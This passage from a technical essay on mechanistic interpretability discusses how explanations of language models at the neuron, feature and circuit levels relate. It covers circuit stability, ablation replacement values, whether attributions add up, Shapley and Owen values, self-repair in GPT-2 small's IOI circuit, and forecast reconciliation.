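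Both answers are right, and the choice between them depends on whether the task includes working out the positions. Earlier researchers graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation answer, and all three appeared to make mistakes. But the methods relied on values from other prompts, and when Miller and colleagues graded them against the answer based on such values, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The same choice arises with IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include how the model decides that a name should come next, while replacement with an average suits one who only wants to know how it picks the name.

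### When claims share a word

Words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" hide many differences of this kind. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. An *estimator* is a procedure for approximating it. Different results from two estimators of the same estimand indicate a measurement problem, but results for different estimands can differ and both be correct.

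Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. "This layer represents refusal" could mean that a classifier can predict refusal from the layer's activations. It could mean that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, over some set of prompts. Or it could mean that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse on one prompt where a user had tricked it into complying. Evidence for the first meaning does not establish the second, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The classifier would then succeed even if the model never used the activations that the classifier reads.

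Suppose a feature-level study locates refusal in layer 12 because a classifier can detect it from that layer's activations, and a circuit-level study finds that ablating layer 12 has no effect on refusal. Both studies can be correct. They would conflict only if the first also claimed that the model uses the information the classifier detects.

Even when two researchers mean the same thing, their experiments may not be able to distinguish their hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They call hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart an *equivalence class*. If two explanations are in the same class, the evidence gives no reason to prefer one, and the useful next step is to find an experiment that separates them.

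### Do true accounts have to fit together?

How often "both can stand" is the right verdict depends on how the levels relate to each other.

One view is that true claims about a network can never contradict each other, even at different levels, because blocks, neurons and connections are all ways of describing the same arithmetic. Anyone with the network's weights can compute its output for any input and any intervention, whereas neuroscientists can observe only part of a brain. If a neuron-level account implies that a certain ablation flips the verb, and a component-level account implies that it doesn't, running the ablation shows which prediction is wrong.

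This is true of fully specified claims, and it is a good reason not to dismiss a contradiction as a difference of perspective. But few explanations are that precise. "This neuron detects plural nouns" is a summary with exceptions, and a feature-level account that omits the SAE's error describes only part of the computation. Even when we know the function completely, several explanations can fit it equally well.

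Another view draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal, add the last digits first and carry when the sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, gears or silicon chips carry out those steps. Each level has its own question and its own standard for a good answer, and finding gears inside would not refute the claim that the register works in decimal.

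He and colleagues apply the same scheme to grammar. "The model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, works out its number and then chooses the verb's number" is algorithmic, and "these neurons encode the subject's number" concerns implementation. A study that supports one of these claims may leave the other two open.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take pluralism further and reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. They point out that biological mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation, while a lower-level explanation accounts for that step by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real. They argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves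 their purpose, such as controlling outputs, understanding generalisation or detecting deception.

These are good reasons to keep several descriptions, but the descriptions should still make the same prediction for the same experiment. If an account of a cell's ion channels implied that the cell could not fire, but it did, biologists would conclude that something in the account was wrong. He et al. likewise expect Marr's levels to be consistent, and treat inconsistency as a reason to investigate further.

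Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, place neurons, circuits and modules all at Marr's implementation level, where they differ only in how much detail they include. A claim about a neuron and a claim about a circuit may therefore answer the same question. Vilas and colleagues add that researchers often choose between such units arbitrarily, for example by following earlier studies.

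*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test against neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to some property should check whether the relevant computation can also be found in the wider population. One who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons or a local circuit would be enough to explain the behaviour. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read task variables from population activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. In pythia-1b, a single direction in an attention head's output accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement, so a test of this kind favours a finer unit than the whole head.

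Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions that depend on it. Ablations in networks raise the same problem, since later components can partly compensate for the ablated part. Two accounts can therefore agree on an ablation's effect but disagree about the part's role. To choose between them, researchers need to work out where the ablation should have an effect under each account, and which later activations should stay the same.

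After testing the neighbouring levels, a researcher might keep the original unit, adopt a more abstract description, or conclude that each level captures part of the mechanism. The proposal is based on examples from neuroscience and earlier interpretability work, and it has no threshold for how poorly a unit must perform before researchers abandon it. But it is the most useful of the three views for someone with two explanations, because instead of arguing about which level is right, researchers can run experiments that could show one of them is inadequate.

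### Checking for noise at one level

Before blaming the levels for a disagreement, one should measure how much two analyses disagree at the same level. For circuits, the usual measure is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 24 components each that share 9 have an overlap of 9/39, or 0.23. If someone drew both at random from 234 components, the overlap would be about 0.05.

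Li and Subramani built circuits for each task with integrated gradients and again with RelP. The two versions of a task's circuit overlapped by an average of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients, so changing the method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks made up 95% of the IOI circuit found with integrated gradients but 19% of the one found with RelP.

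Li and Subramani used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of putting activations from an altered prompt into the original run, and RelP to estimate the effect of doing the reverse. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the methods estimated different quantities, not from noise. Either way, if two researchers use different attribution methods at different levels, a low overlap between their circuits is little evidence that the levels themselves differ.

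The check needs repeating for each quantity, because only some results hold when the method changes. The average necessity of component circuits was 0.56 with integrated gradients but only 0.11 with RelP, so their measured importance depends heavily on the method used to find them. Neuron circuits were more specific than component circuits by at least 21 percentage points with either method, which makes that difference much harder to explain as a product of the method.

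The same method can find different circuits when it is run on different samples. When Makou and colleagues repeated their search on new samples of words from the same frequency band, the overlap between the resulting circuits ranged from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 less. Without the repeated searches within a band, an overlap of 0.37 between bands in the largest model would look like good evidence for different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues also found that keeping only the connections selected in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so repeated searches can improve a circuit as well as test it.

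Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain why circuits are so unstable. For one prompt $x$ and one altered version $x'$, a researcher can compute the effect $S(e, x, x')$ of a connection $e$ exactly. But a claim about a task concerns the average effect over all such pairs,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

and the researcher can only estimate this from a sample. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that they varied widely from prompt to prompt. Fast attribution methods add their own errors. Choosing a circuit then turns continuous scores into a yes or no for each connection, so a small change in score can move a connection in or out.

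They recommend *bootstrapping*, which means resampling the original prompts with replacement, repeating the whole search on the new dataset, and seeing how much the circuit changes. They used 100 resampled datasets. The average overlap between the resulting circuits belongs in the entry for uncertainty, but it measures only how much the circuit depends on which prompts were sampled. To learn how much the choice of method matters, a researcher also has to vary the altered prompts, the attribution method and the rule for selecting units.

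### Checking the replacement value

The original study reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues obtained scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit by changing how they ablated the rest of the model. Ablating individual connections instead of whole units raised the score. Using activations from another prompt instead of an average tended to lower it, and so did ablating every token position instead of only those outside the specified positions.

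Later work has found similar problems in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) covers circuits that researchers found by swapping in activations from an altered prompt, including circuits for completing a Python function's documentation. When the researchers swapped in average activations instead, these circuits had zero accuracy in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 92% accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B. Someone who tested only one kind of replacement value could easily mistake this for a difference between the models.

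In Li and Subramani's experiments, by contrast, the choice between zeros and averages as replacement values mattered little. The accuracy losses from the two had a correlation of 0.97 for component circuits and 0.86 for neuron circuits. This is probably because they ablated only the circuit, a small part of the network, whereas a test of faithfulness ablates everything else. The results in *Circuit Condensation* also suggest that the replacement value matters more as researchers ablate more connections. Checking different replacement values is therefore most important for claims that a circuit can produce a behaviour on its own.

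Changing the replacement value can also help to interpret a small effect. In the copying experiment, the connections found for one frequency band helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. The advantage was no longer significant when Makou and colleagues used averages, and it nearly disappeared when they used zeros. They concluded that the advantage probably came from the ablation method. However, zero ablation damaged the larger models so badly that it left little room to detect a difference.

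Sometimes the better response to a disagreement is to change the measurement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concerns backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads involved in indirect object identification stop working. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with a score of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the value that replaced the head's output, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by ablating heads in combination scored 0.94 to 0.97 across all four replacement values tried. If two explanations disagree about a head that might be a backup, ablating it alone is the wrong test at any level of explanation.

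## Checking whether contributions add up

The simplest way to check whether two levels agree is to add up the contributions of the smaller units and compare the sum with the contribution of the larger one. If an MLP block has a contribution of 7 and its neurons' contributions total 5, the gap needs explaining, but it may be harmless because only some contributions have to sum. Those calculated from one gradient at one place in the network must have the same total however the researcher divides up the activations. Contributions from different layers usually overlap, so their sum means little. The effects of ablating units one at a time need not sum to the effect of ablating them together, and in one well-studied circuit the sum and the joint effect differ by a factor of about two.

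### One gradient at one site

A *site* is one place in the network, for example the MLP activations of layer 10 at the last token. Let $x$ be the activation vector at a site on one input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the metric $m$ there, so that $g_i$ is the rate at which $m$ rises as neuron $i$'s activation rises. Measured against a baseline of zero, the contribution of neuron $i$ is $x_i g_i$. For a feature the corresponding rate is $g \cdot d_j$, because raising $f_j$ moves the activations along $d_j$. Taking the dot product of $g$ with both sides of the SAE equation gives

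$$\sum_i x_i g_i \;=\; g \cdot x \;=\; \sum_j f_j\,(g \cdot d_j) + g \cdot b + g \cdot \varepsilon$$

Neurons and features therefore have the same total, provided that the feature side includes the offset $b$ and the error $\varepsilon$.

Suppose $x = (3, 1)$ and $g = (2, -1)$, and the SAE has no offset. Its two features have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and strengths 2 and 1. The SAE reconstructs $x$ as $(2.6, 0.8)$, which leaves an error of $(0.4, 0.2)$.

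| Description | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1 | 5 |
| Features and error | 2 × 2 = 4, 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and 0.6 for the error | 5 |

The two descriptions give the same total but divide it differently. The second neuron reduces the behaviour, but neither feature does. The contributions therefore have to be added with their signs. With absolute values, which some circuit searches use for ranking, the neurons total 7 and the features still total 5.

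This identity is purely algebraic and would hold for any vector in place of $g$. If the check passes, the researcher used the same activations and gradient for both descriptions and left nothing out. Setting $x$ to zero might still not lower $m$ by 5, because $m$ may be nonlinear between $x$ and zero. A failed check is more informative, because it always means there is a bug or a mismatch in the settings.

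When the baseline is another prompt, with activations $x'$, feature strengths $f'$ and error $\varepsilon'$, the same argument gives

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,g_i = \sum_j (f_j - f'_j)(g \cdot d_j) + g \cdot (\varepsilon - \varepsilon')$$

and the offset cancels.

### What breaks the identity

Dropping the error term is the easiest mistake to make. In the example, the feature contributions alone add up to 4.4 instead of 5. The error vector has only 2% of the squared length of $x$, but it accounts for 12% of the total contribution because it points in a direction that matters to the output. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the missing share is small.

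Measuring neurons and features from different baselines also breaks the identity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, lists several common baselines, including all zeros, the average of the data, and a sample from it. If the researcher measures neurons from a baseline of $x' = (1, 1)$ and features from zero, the neuron contributions total 4 and the feature contributions total 5. The gap is $g \cdot x' = 1$, so the researcher can easily diagnose this kind of mismatch and convert one set of contributions to the other's baseline.

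Integrated gradients can cause a less obvious failure, because the average gradient depends on the path. If the whole vector moves along one path, neurons and features share the same average gradient, and the identity holds with that average in place of $g$. If each unit moves along its own path while the others stay fixed, the gradients are averaged over different paths, and the identity can fail. Take $m = uv$, with both units going from 0 to 1. Moving $u$ alone while $v$ stays at 1 gives $u$ a contribution of 1. Doing the same for $v$ also gives 1, so the total is 2, although $m$ rises only from 0 to 1. Moving both together gives each a contribution of 0.5, for a total of 1.

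Arora and colleagues compare three versions of integrated gradients for internal units. *Conductance* moves the network's inputs along a straight line and, at every step, multiplies the gradient at the unit by how far the unit moved. A second version multiplies the average gradient by the unit's overall change, which is accurate only if the unit moves at a fairly steady rate. If an input $u$ goes from 0 to 1, with $y = u^2$ and $m = y^2$, conductance gives $y$ a contribution of 1, the true change in $m$, while the second version gives 0.67. The third version treats the unit as if it were an input and moves it directly. In their formula for this version, each unit moves alone, so the contributions may not add up, as happened with $u$ and $v$.

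Averaging the gradients first still gives neurons and features equal totals, since both use the same average gradient, but that total may be wrong. Checking that the two totals agree is therefore separate from checking that they match the actual change in the output.

### Only a cut can be summed

Suppose an attention head copies information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last position, and a later neuron turns it into a 4-logit preference for "are". If there is no other route, removing either the head or the neuron loses all 4 logits. Both contributions are correct, but adding them gives 8 because the same effect passes through both units.

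To avoid counting anything twice, the units in a sum must form a *cut*, a set of connections that every path from input to output crosses exactly once. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which defines conductance, has the basic result: the conductances of any single hidden layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in the network's output. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for input $i$ splits into one term per neuron:

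$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$ Integrated gradients for the inputs already sum to the change in output, and the chain rule only sorts that total by neuron. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that a neuron's total conductance equals the integrated gradient along the path that the hidden layer itself follows, which makes it much cheaper to compute. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022), the calculation also extends to a group of neurons in one layer. The group's value is then the sum of its members', which is the kind of agreement between levels that we want.

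These results hold only if every path goes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each block, so the MLP neurons of one layer alone are not a cut. The cut must also include everything else that enters the stream at that point, namely the layer's attention heads and the stream from the previous layer. With a single gradient $g$ taken at the stream after the layer, the contributions of all these parts and of the constant $b_2$ sum to $g \cdot h_L$.

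A cut is easier to understand as a set of connections than as a set of units. Suppose unit $u$ sends 0.4 of its effect directly to the output and 0.6 through a later unit $v$. The total effects of $u$ and $v$ are 1 and 0.6, which sum to 1.6, while their direct effects are 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to 1. The direct shares of a logit add up across every component in the network, even though the components feed each other, because each path enters the final sum through the last connection of exactly one component.

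The total contribution of a circuit spread over many layers does not equal the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains. When Arora and colleagues scored connections between neurons, they could either include effects that passed through the MLP blocks in between or count only direct effects. Circuits built from direct effects were more faithful.

*Shapley Flow* (2020) turns the idea of a cut into an attribution method by giving credit to the connections of a causal graph. It has a rule called *boundary consistency*. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) states it, a connection that belongs to two different cuts must get the same credit in both:

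$$\phi_{B_1}(e) = \phi_{B_2}(e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \text{cut}(B_1) \cap \text{cut}(B_2)$$

The method updates the graph one connection at a time and passes each change along towards the output. The order of updates matters because, if a cut treats the far side of the graph as a black box, some sequences of updates inside that box can't occur, and averaging over all conceivable sequences would break the rule. The examples concern relations between input variables, such as the indirect effect of age in a dataset about income, not the inside of a language model.

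### Methods that conserve the total

Integrated gradients conserve the total because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. If $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves from the baseline to the actual input, then

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

Researchers call this property *completeness*, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. In practice, they approximate the integral with a sum over a few points, so the two sides differ slightly. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, treat this gap as a numerical error to monitor and reduce by adding points. They work on forecasts of bank losses, but the same check takes almost no compute in a neural network and is worth running before attributing a mismatch to the levels.

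*Relevance propagation* starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, using rules that keep the total constant. RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to find their 200 neurons, borrows from this approach. For a linear function $w \cdot x$, the products $x_i w_i$ sum exactly to the output. Treating the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants makes those parts of a transformer linear, so they conserve the total automatically.

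The MLP block of most recent models is harder because it multiplies two linear functions of its input. Doubling the input quadruples the output, and for any function like that, the products of inputs and gradients sum to twice the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, where the same thing happens. If $X = 3$, $Q = 4X = 12$ and $K = 5X = 15$, the product $QK$ is 180. The gradient with respect to $X$ is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, so the estimated effect of setting $X$ to zero is $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true effect. Halving the gradient at each multiplication corrects this. Without the correction, the estimated contribution of a path through three such MLP blocks would be eight times its true value.

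The conservation proof for RelP applies to contributions measured from a baseline of zero. When the baseline is an altered prompt, RelP computes its constants from the original prompt alone, so the contributions need not add up to the difference between the two outputs.

Two attribution methods can both conserve the total exactly and still rank the units very differently, so a correct total doesn't settle which units deserve the credit. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, for example about the baseline, the path or the conservation rule. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

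### Shapley and Owen values

Another way to guarantee that contributions add up to the overall change in output is to switch units on one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. Mei and Lin describe banks doing this when a forecast changes between two runs. The banks replace one input with its new value, run the model again, and go on to the next input. However, the amount credited to each input depends on the order in which the inputs are replaced.

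*Shapley values*, from the theory of cooperative games, remove this dependence by averaging over every order. Let $N$ be the set of units and $v(S)$ the metric when only the units in $S$ are working, minus its value when none are. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley values always sum to $v(N)$.

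The Shapley values of a group's members need not sum to the Shapley value of the group as a whole. Suppose a metric rises by 12 only if an attention head and two neurons in the same MLP block are all working. If we treat the head and the two neurons as three players, the one added last gets all the credit. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4, and the two neurons' values sum to 8. If we treat the block as a single player instead, there are only two players and each is last half the time, so the block's value is 6.

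Both calculations are correct. They differ because the 12 points come from an interaction, and Shapley values split an interaction differently depending on the number of players. If the first neuron also raised the metric by 2 points on its own, both calculations would assign the full 2 points to the block.

*Owen values* fix the mismatch by averaging only over orders that keep each group together. The example has four such orders, because the head can come first or last and the two neurons can come in either order. The head is last in two of these orders and gets 6, and each neuron is last in one and gets 3.

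| | Shapley values of three units | Shapley values of two groups | Owen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 4 | | 3 |
| Second neuron | 4 | | 3 |
| MLP block | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Attention head | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

For $k$ groups $T_1, \dots, T_k$, and a unit $i$ in group $T_j$, the general formula is

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H} \sum_{S \subseteq T_j \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|H|!\,(k - |H| - 1)!}{k!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|T_j| - |S| - 1)!}{|T_j|!}\,\big[v(U_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(U_H \cup S)\big]$$

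where $H$ runs over sets of groups other than $T_j$, and $U_H$ contains all the units in those groups. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, explain why this sums correctly. One can compute an Owen value in two steps, first finding the group's Shapley value when only some of its members are present, and then treating that number as the payoff of a second game among the members. The second game shares out exactly what the group earned in the first.

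Owen values also take less computation. With 20 units, computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating about a million combinations. If the units form five groups of four, Owen values require at most 1,152, according to a formula from Mei and Lin. But Mei and Lin stress that Owen values divide credit differently, so computing them is not a faster way to get Shapley values. They advise fixing the groups before looking at any results, because a researcher who can choose the groups afterwards can also change who gets the credit.

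A bigger restriction for neural networks is that Owen values require every unit to belong to exactly one group. Each neuron belongs to one MLP block but takes part in many SAE features. Owen values could therefore make the contributions of neurons consistent with those of blocks, but not with those of features.

Most published uses of Owen values concern input features rather than internal units. Sussek and Heindorf explain predictions about networks that change over time by splitting the credit for each event among its properties. In the process, they found that a common implementation of one model was reading timestamps incorrectly. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, divide an image into regions and the regions into pixels, and report that badly drawn regions give misleading results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* mentions a Shapley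 method for single neurons among related work, but none of these papers computes Owen values for neurons inside blocks. That approach is still only a proposal, and so is the alternative of computing each level separately and adjusting the numbers afterwards, as forecasters do.

### Ablation effects need not sum

No conservation rule requires ablation effects to add up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives an unusually clear measurement of how they can fail to, using the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Three *primary name-mover* heads copy the right name to the output, and eight *backup name-movers* do more of this copying when the primaries are missing. The paper measures the IOI margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. In the intact model, the margin is 2.57.

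| Heads removed | Sum of single effects on the margin | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing a random set of eleven heads had a roughly additive effect, so the excess isn't just a result of removing that many heads. The first two rows show that single effects sum fairly well within the primaries and within the backups. Checking either group alone would therefore have missed the interaction between them, which appears only when both are removed.

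The figures in the table also give the effects of removing the groups in sequence. Removing the primaries first causes a drop of 0.28, and then removing the backups causes a further drop of 1.02. In the opposite order, the drops are 0.30 for the backups and 1.00 for the primaries. Both sequences sum to 1.30 because both end with the two groups removed. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.64 for the primaries and 0.66 for the backups. The primaries' contribution can therefore be 0.28, 0.64 or 1.00, depending on whether the researcher measures the effect of removing them first, the average over both orders, or the effect of removing them second. Two explanations that report different figures for this reason don't contradict each other.

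The general form is simple for two units. If $\Delta_u$ and $\Delta_v$ are the drops in the metric from ablating each alone, and $\Delta_{uv}$ is the drop from ablating both, the interaction is

$$I_{uv} = \Delta_{uv} - \Delta_u - \Delta_v$$

For the two groups of heads, this gives 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. With more units, the joint effect is exactly the sum of one term for every non-empty subset, including the single units. Eleven heads have 2,047 terms, which is too many to list. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids listing them by measuring a head's effect before and after removing the primaries. The difference equals the sum of all the interactions between that head and the primaries.

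An interaction comes from curvature. Let $m(s, t)$ be the metric when one unit is a fraction $s$ of the way to its ablated value and the other a fraction $t$. Then

$$I_{uv} = -\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt$$

which is zero if the effect of one unit never depends on the state of the other. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, uses an identity of this kind for parts removed from two different layers. For any number of layers, the error from treating the parts as independent splits into one term per layer and a remainder for interactions between layers. If a researcher ablates only the MLP block in some layer, that layer's own term is zero, because no other part of the layer reads the block's output. Ablating an attention head is different, since the MLP block that follows it now gets a different input.

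Khemais does not yet have a usable bound on the remainder, so we can't determine from theory alone when it is safe to ignore. A search for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct found a measurable interaction in three of five cases, so the size of the problem varies even within one task. Khemais also cites parallel work on activation patching in which interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. This suggests that replacing an activation with its value on a similar prompt should often produce effects that are closer to additive than setting it to zero would.

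### Self-repair

The excess in GPT-2 small is a case of *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tracked it through the heads' direct shares of the margin, which are safe to add. The primaries contribute 2.52 in the intact model. Removing them raises the share of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68 and lowers the margin by only 0.28. The combined share of the other 133 heads rises by about as much as that of the backups, from −0.77 to 0.39, so calling only the eight heads "the backups" leaves out about half of the compensation.

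Two further experiments support a causal reading. Holding the eight backups at their normal outputs after removing the primaries removed another 0.57 of the margin, so the backups' response helps preserve it. The second experiment fixed the scale of the normalisation step, which otherwise scales up whatever remains when a component is removed. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

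In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the coupling behind self-repair is already at work in the intact model. In their account, the backup components push against the signal before any ablation, and ablation releases them rather than switching them on. They call such a component a *counterweight*.

They tested this with statements that a model has to judge true or false, using four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these the core, and they adjust its signal by degrees instead of deleting it. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal activation, at 0 it sits halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite version. At each dose they measured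 the contribution of a later neuron or direction $r$, and found that it roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. For example, if $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, opposing the verdict, and +1 when the core's signal is gone. Adding up separate effects counts it as −1, whereas a joint intervention counts it as +1. The difference, $-\gamma_r$, is the interaction.

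Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the range. The slopes also tended to be steeper where the weights connect a direction more closely to the core, which is expected if the coupling is a fixed property of the network. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

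The data in *Conditional Co-Ablation* fit a standing coupling rather well, although the paper describes the backups as dormant. Weakening the primaries in four equal steps raised the size of the backups' outputs by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. Each step added almost the same amount, whereas a switch would have produced a jump somewhere.

Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions because the weights link them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. The line also flattens beyond a dose of −1, and three of the ten IOI heads didn't follow it. But if the account is right, studies with different replacement values will measure different amounts of self-repair, because zero and average ablation correspond to different doses, which vary from prompt to prompt.

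### Attribution methods that model interactions

An ordinary gradient measures the effect of a small change to one activation at a time, so it has the same blind spot as single ablations. Edin and colleagues show how this happens inside an attention head. The head turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function, and takes a weighted average of values from different positions. Suppose two positions hold the same value and have a weight of 0.5 each. Suppressing one score shifts its weight to the other position, and the output stays the same. Only suppressing both has an effect. In general, if $s_k$ is the weight on position $k$ and $g_k$ is the rate at which the output $z$ rises with that weight, the gradient for the score $a_j$ is

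$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

This is close to zero whenever all the positions with sizeable weights have about the same $g$, however much they matter together.

Their method, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways and leaves the forward pass unchanged. First, it recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights, so that positions with different values enter the sum and the gradient doesn't vanish. Second, it treats the normalisation scale as a constant, so a component doesn't lose credit just because the others would be scaled up in its absence. Third, it splits the gradient between the factors of each multiplication, as relevance propagation does. GIM achieved the best results to date on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test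 of how faithful circuits are.

RelP also includes the changes for normalisation and multiplication, but it holds the attention weights constant, so it assigns no contribution to whatever determines which positions a head attends to. Omitting this route is one of the compromises that let its contributions add up neatly. GIM includes the route, but it uses the higher temperature only in the backward pass. Its gradients therefore no longer belong to the function that the network computes, and its contributions need not sum to the change in output. This makes its scores more useful for finding the units that matter than for checking whether contributions add up.

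Ablating heads in combination, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measures interactions directly instead of estimating them, but the researcher has to know which heads to remove first. Replacing the three true primary heads with other sets of three, matched for depth and for the damage caused by removing them, lowered the score for finding the backup heads from 0.94 to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

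## Adjusting contributions with forecast reconciliation

When contributions at one level should sum to those at another but don't, a researcher can keep one level's numbers and discard the other's, or adjust both until they agree. Forecasters solve the same problem with *forecast reconciliation*. The statistics below are well established in forecasting, but no published work appears to apply the method to the contributions of neurons, features or circuits, so every application to a network described here is a proposal.

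### Regional forecasts and a national total

Suppose a company's regional teams each forecast next month's sales in their region, and head office forecasts national sales. Actual regional sales will add up to actual national sales, but the forecasts usually won't. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to teams working separately, with different data, methods and objectives. Forecasts are *coherent* if they add up in the same way as the data. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods for making them coherent. People use these methods in economics, energy, tourism and retail.

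The sums go into a *summing matrix* $S$. If $b$ lists the values at the bottom level and $y$ lists the values at every level, then $y = Sb$. For a circuit made of two groups of features, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_{\text{circuit}} \\ y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_1 \\ b_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row adds the two groups, and the other rows copy them.

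Suppose two groups' contributions must add up to the circuit's, and a researcher estimates the circuit's contribution at 1.00 and the groups' at 0.50 and 0.30. The groups' total is 0.20 too low. *Bottom-up* reconciliation keeps the groups' estimates and lowers the circuit's to 0.80. *Top-down* reconciliation keeps the circuit's estimate and divides it between the groups. Dividing it in the ratio of the groups' original estimates gives 0.625 and 0.375, though forecasters more often take the proportions from past data.

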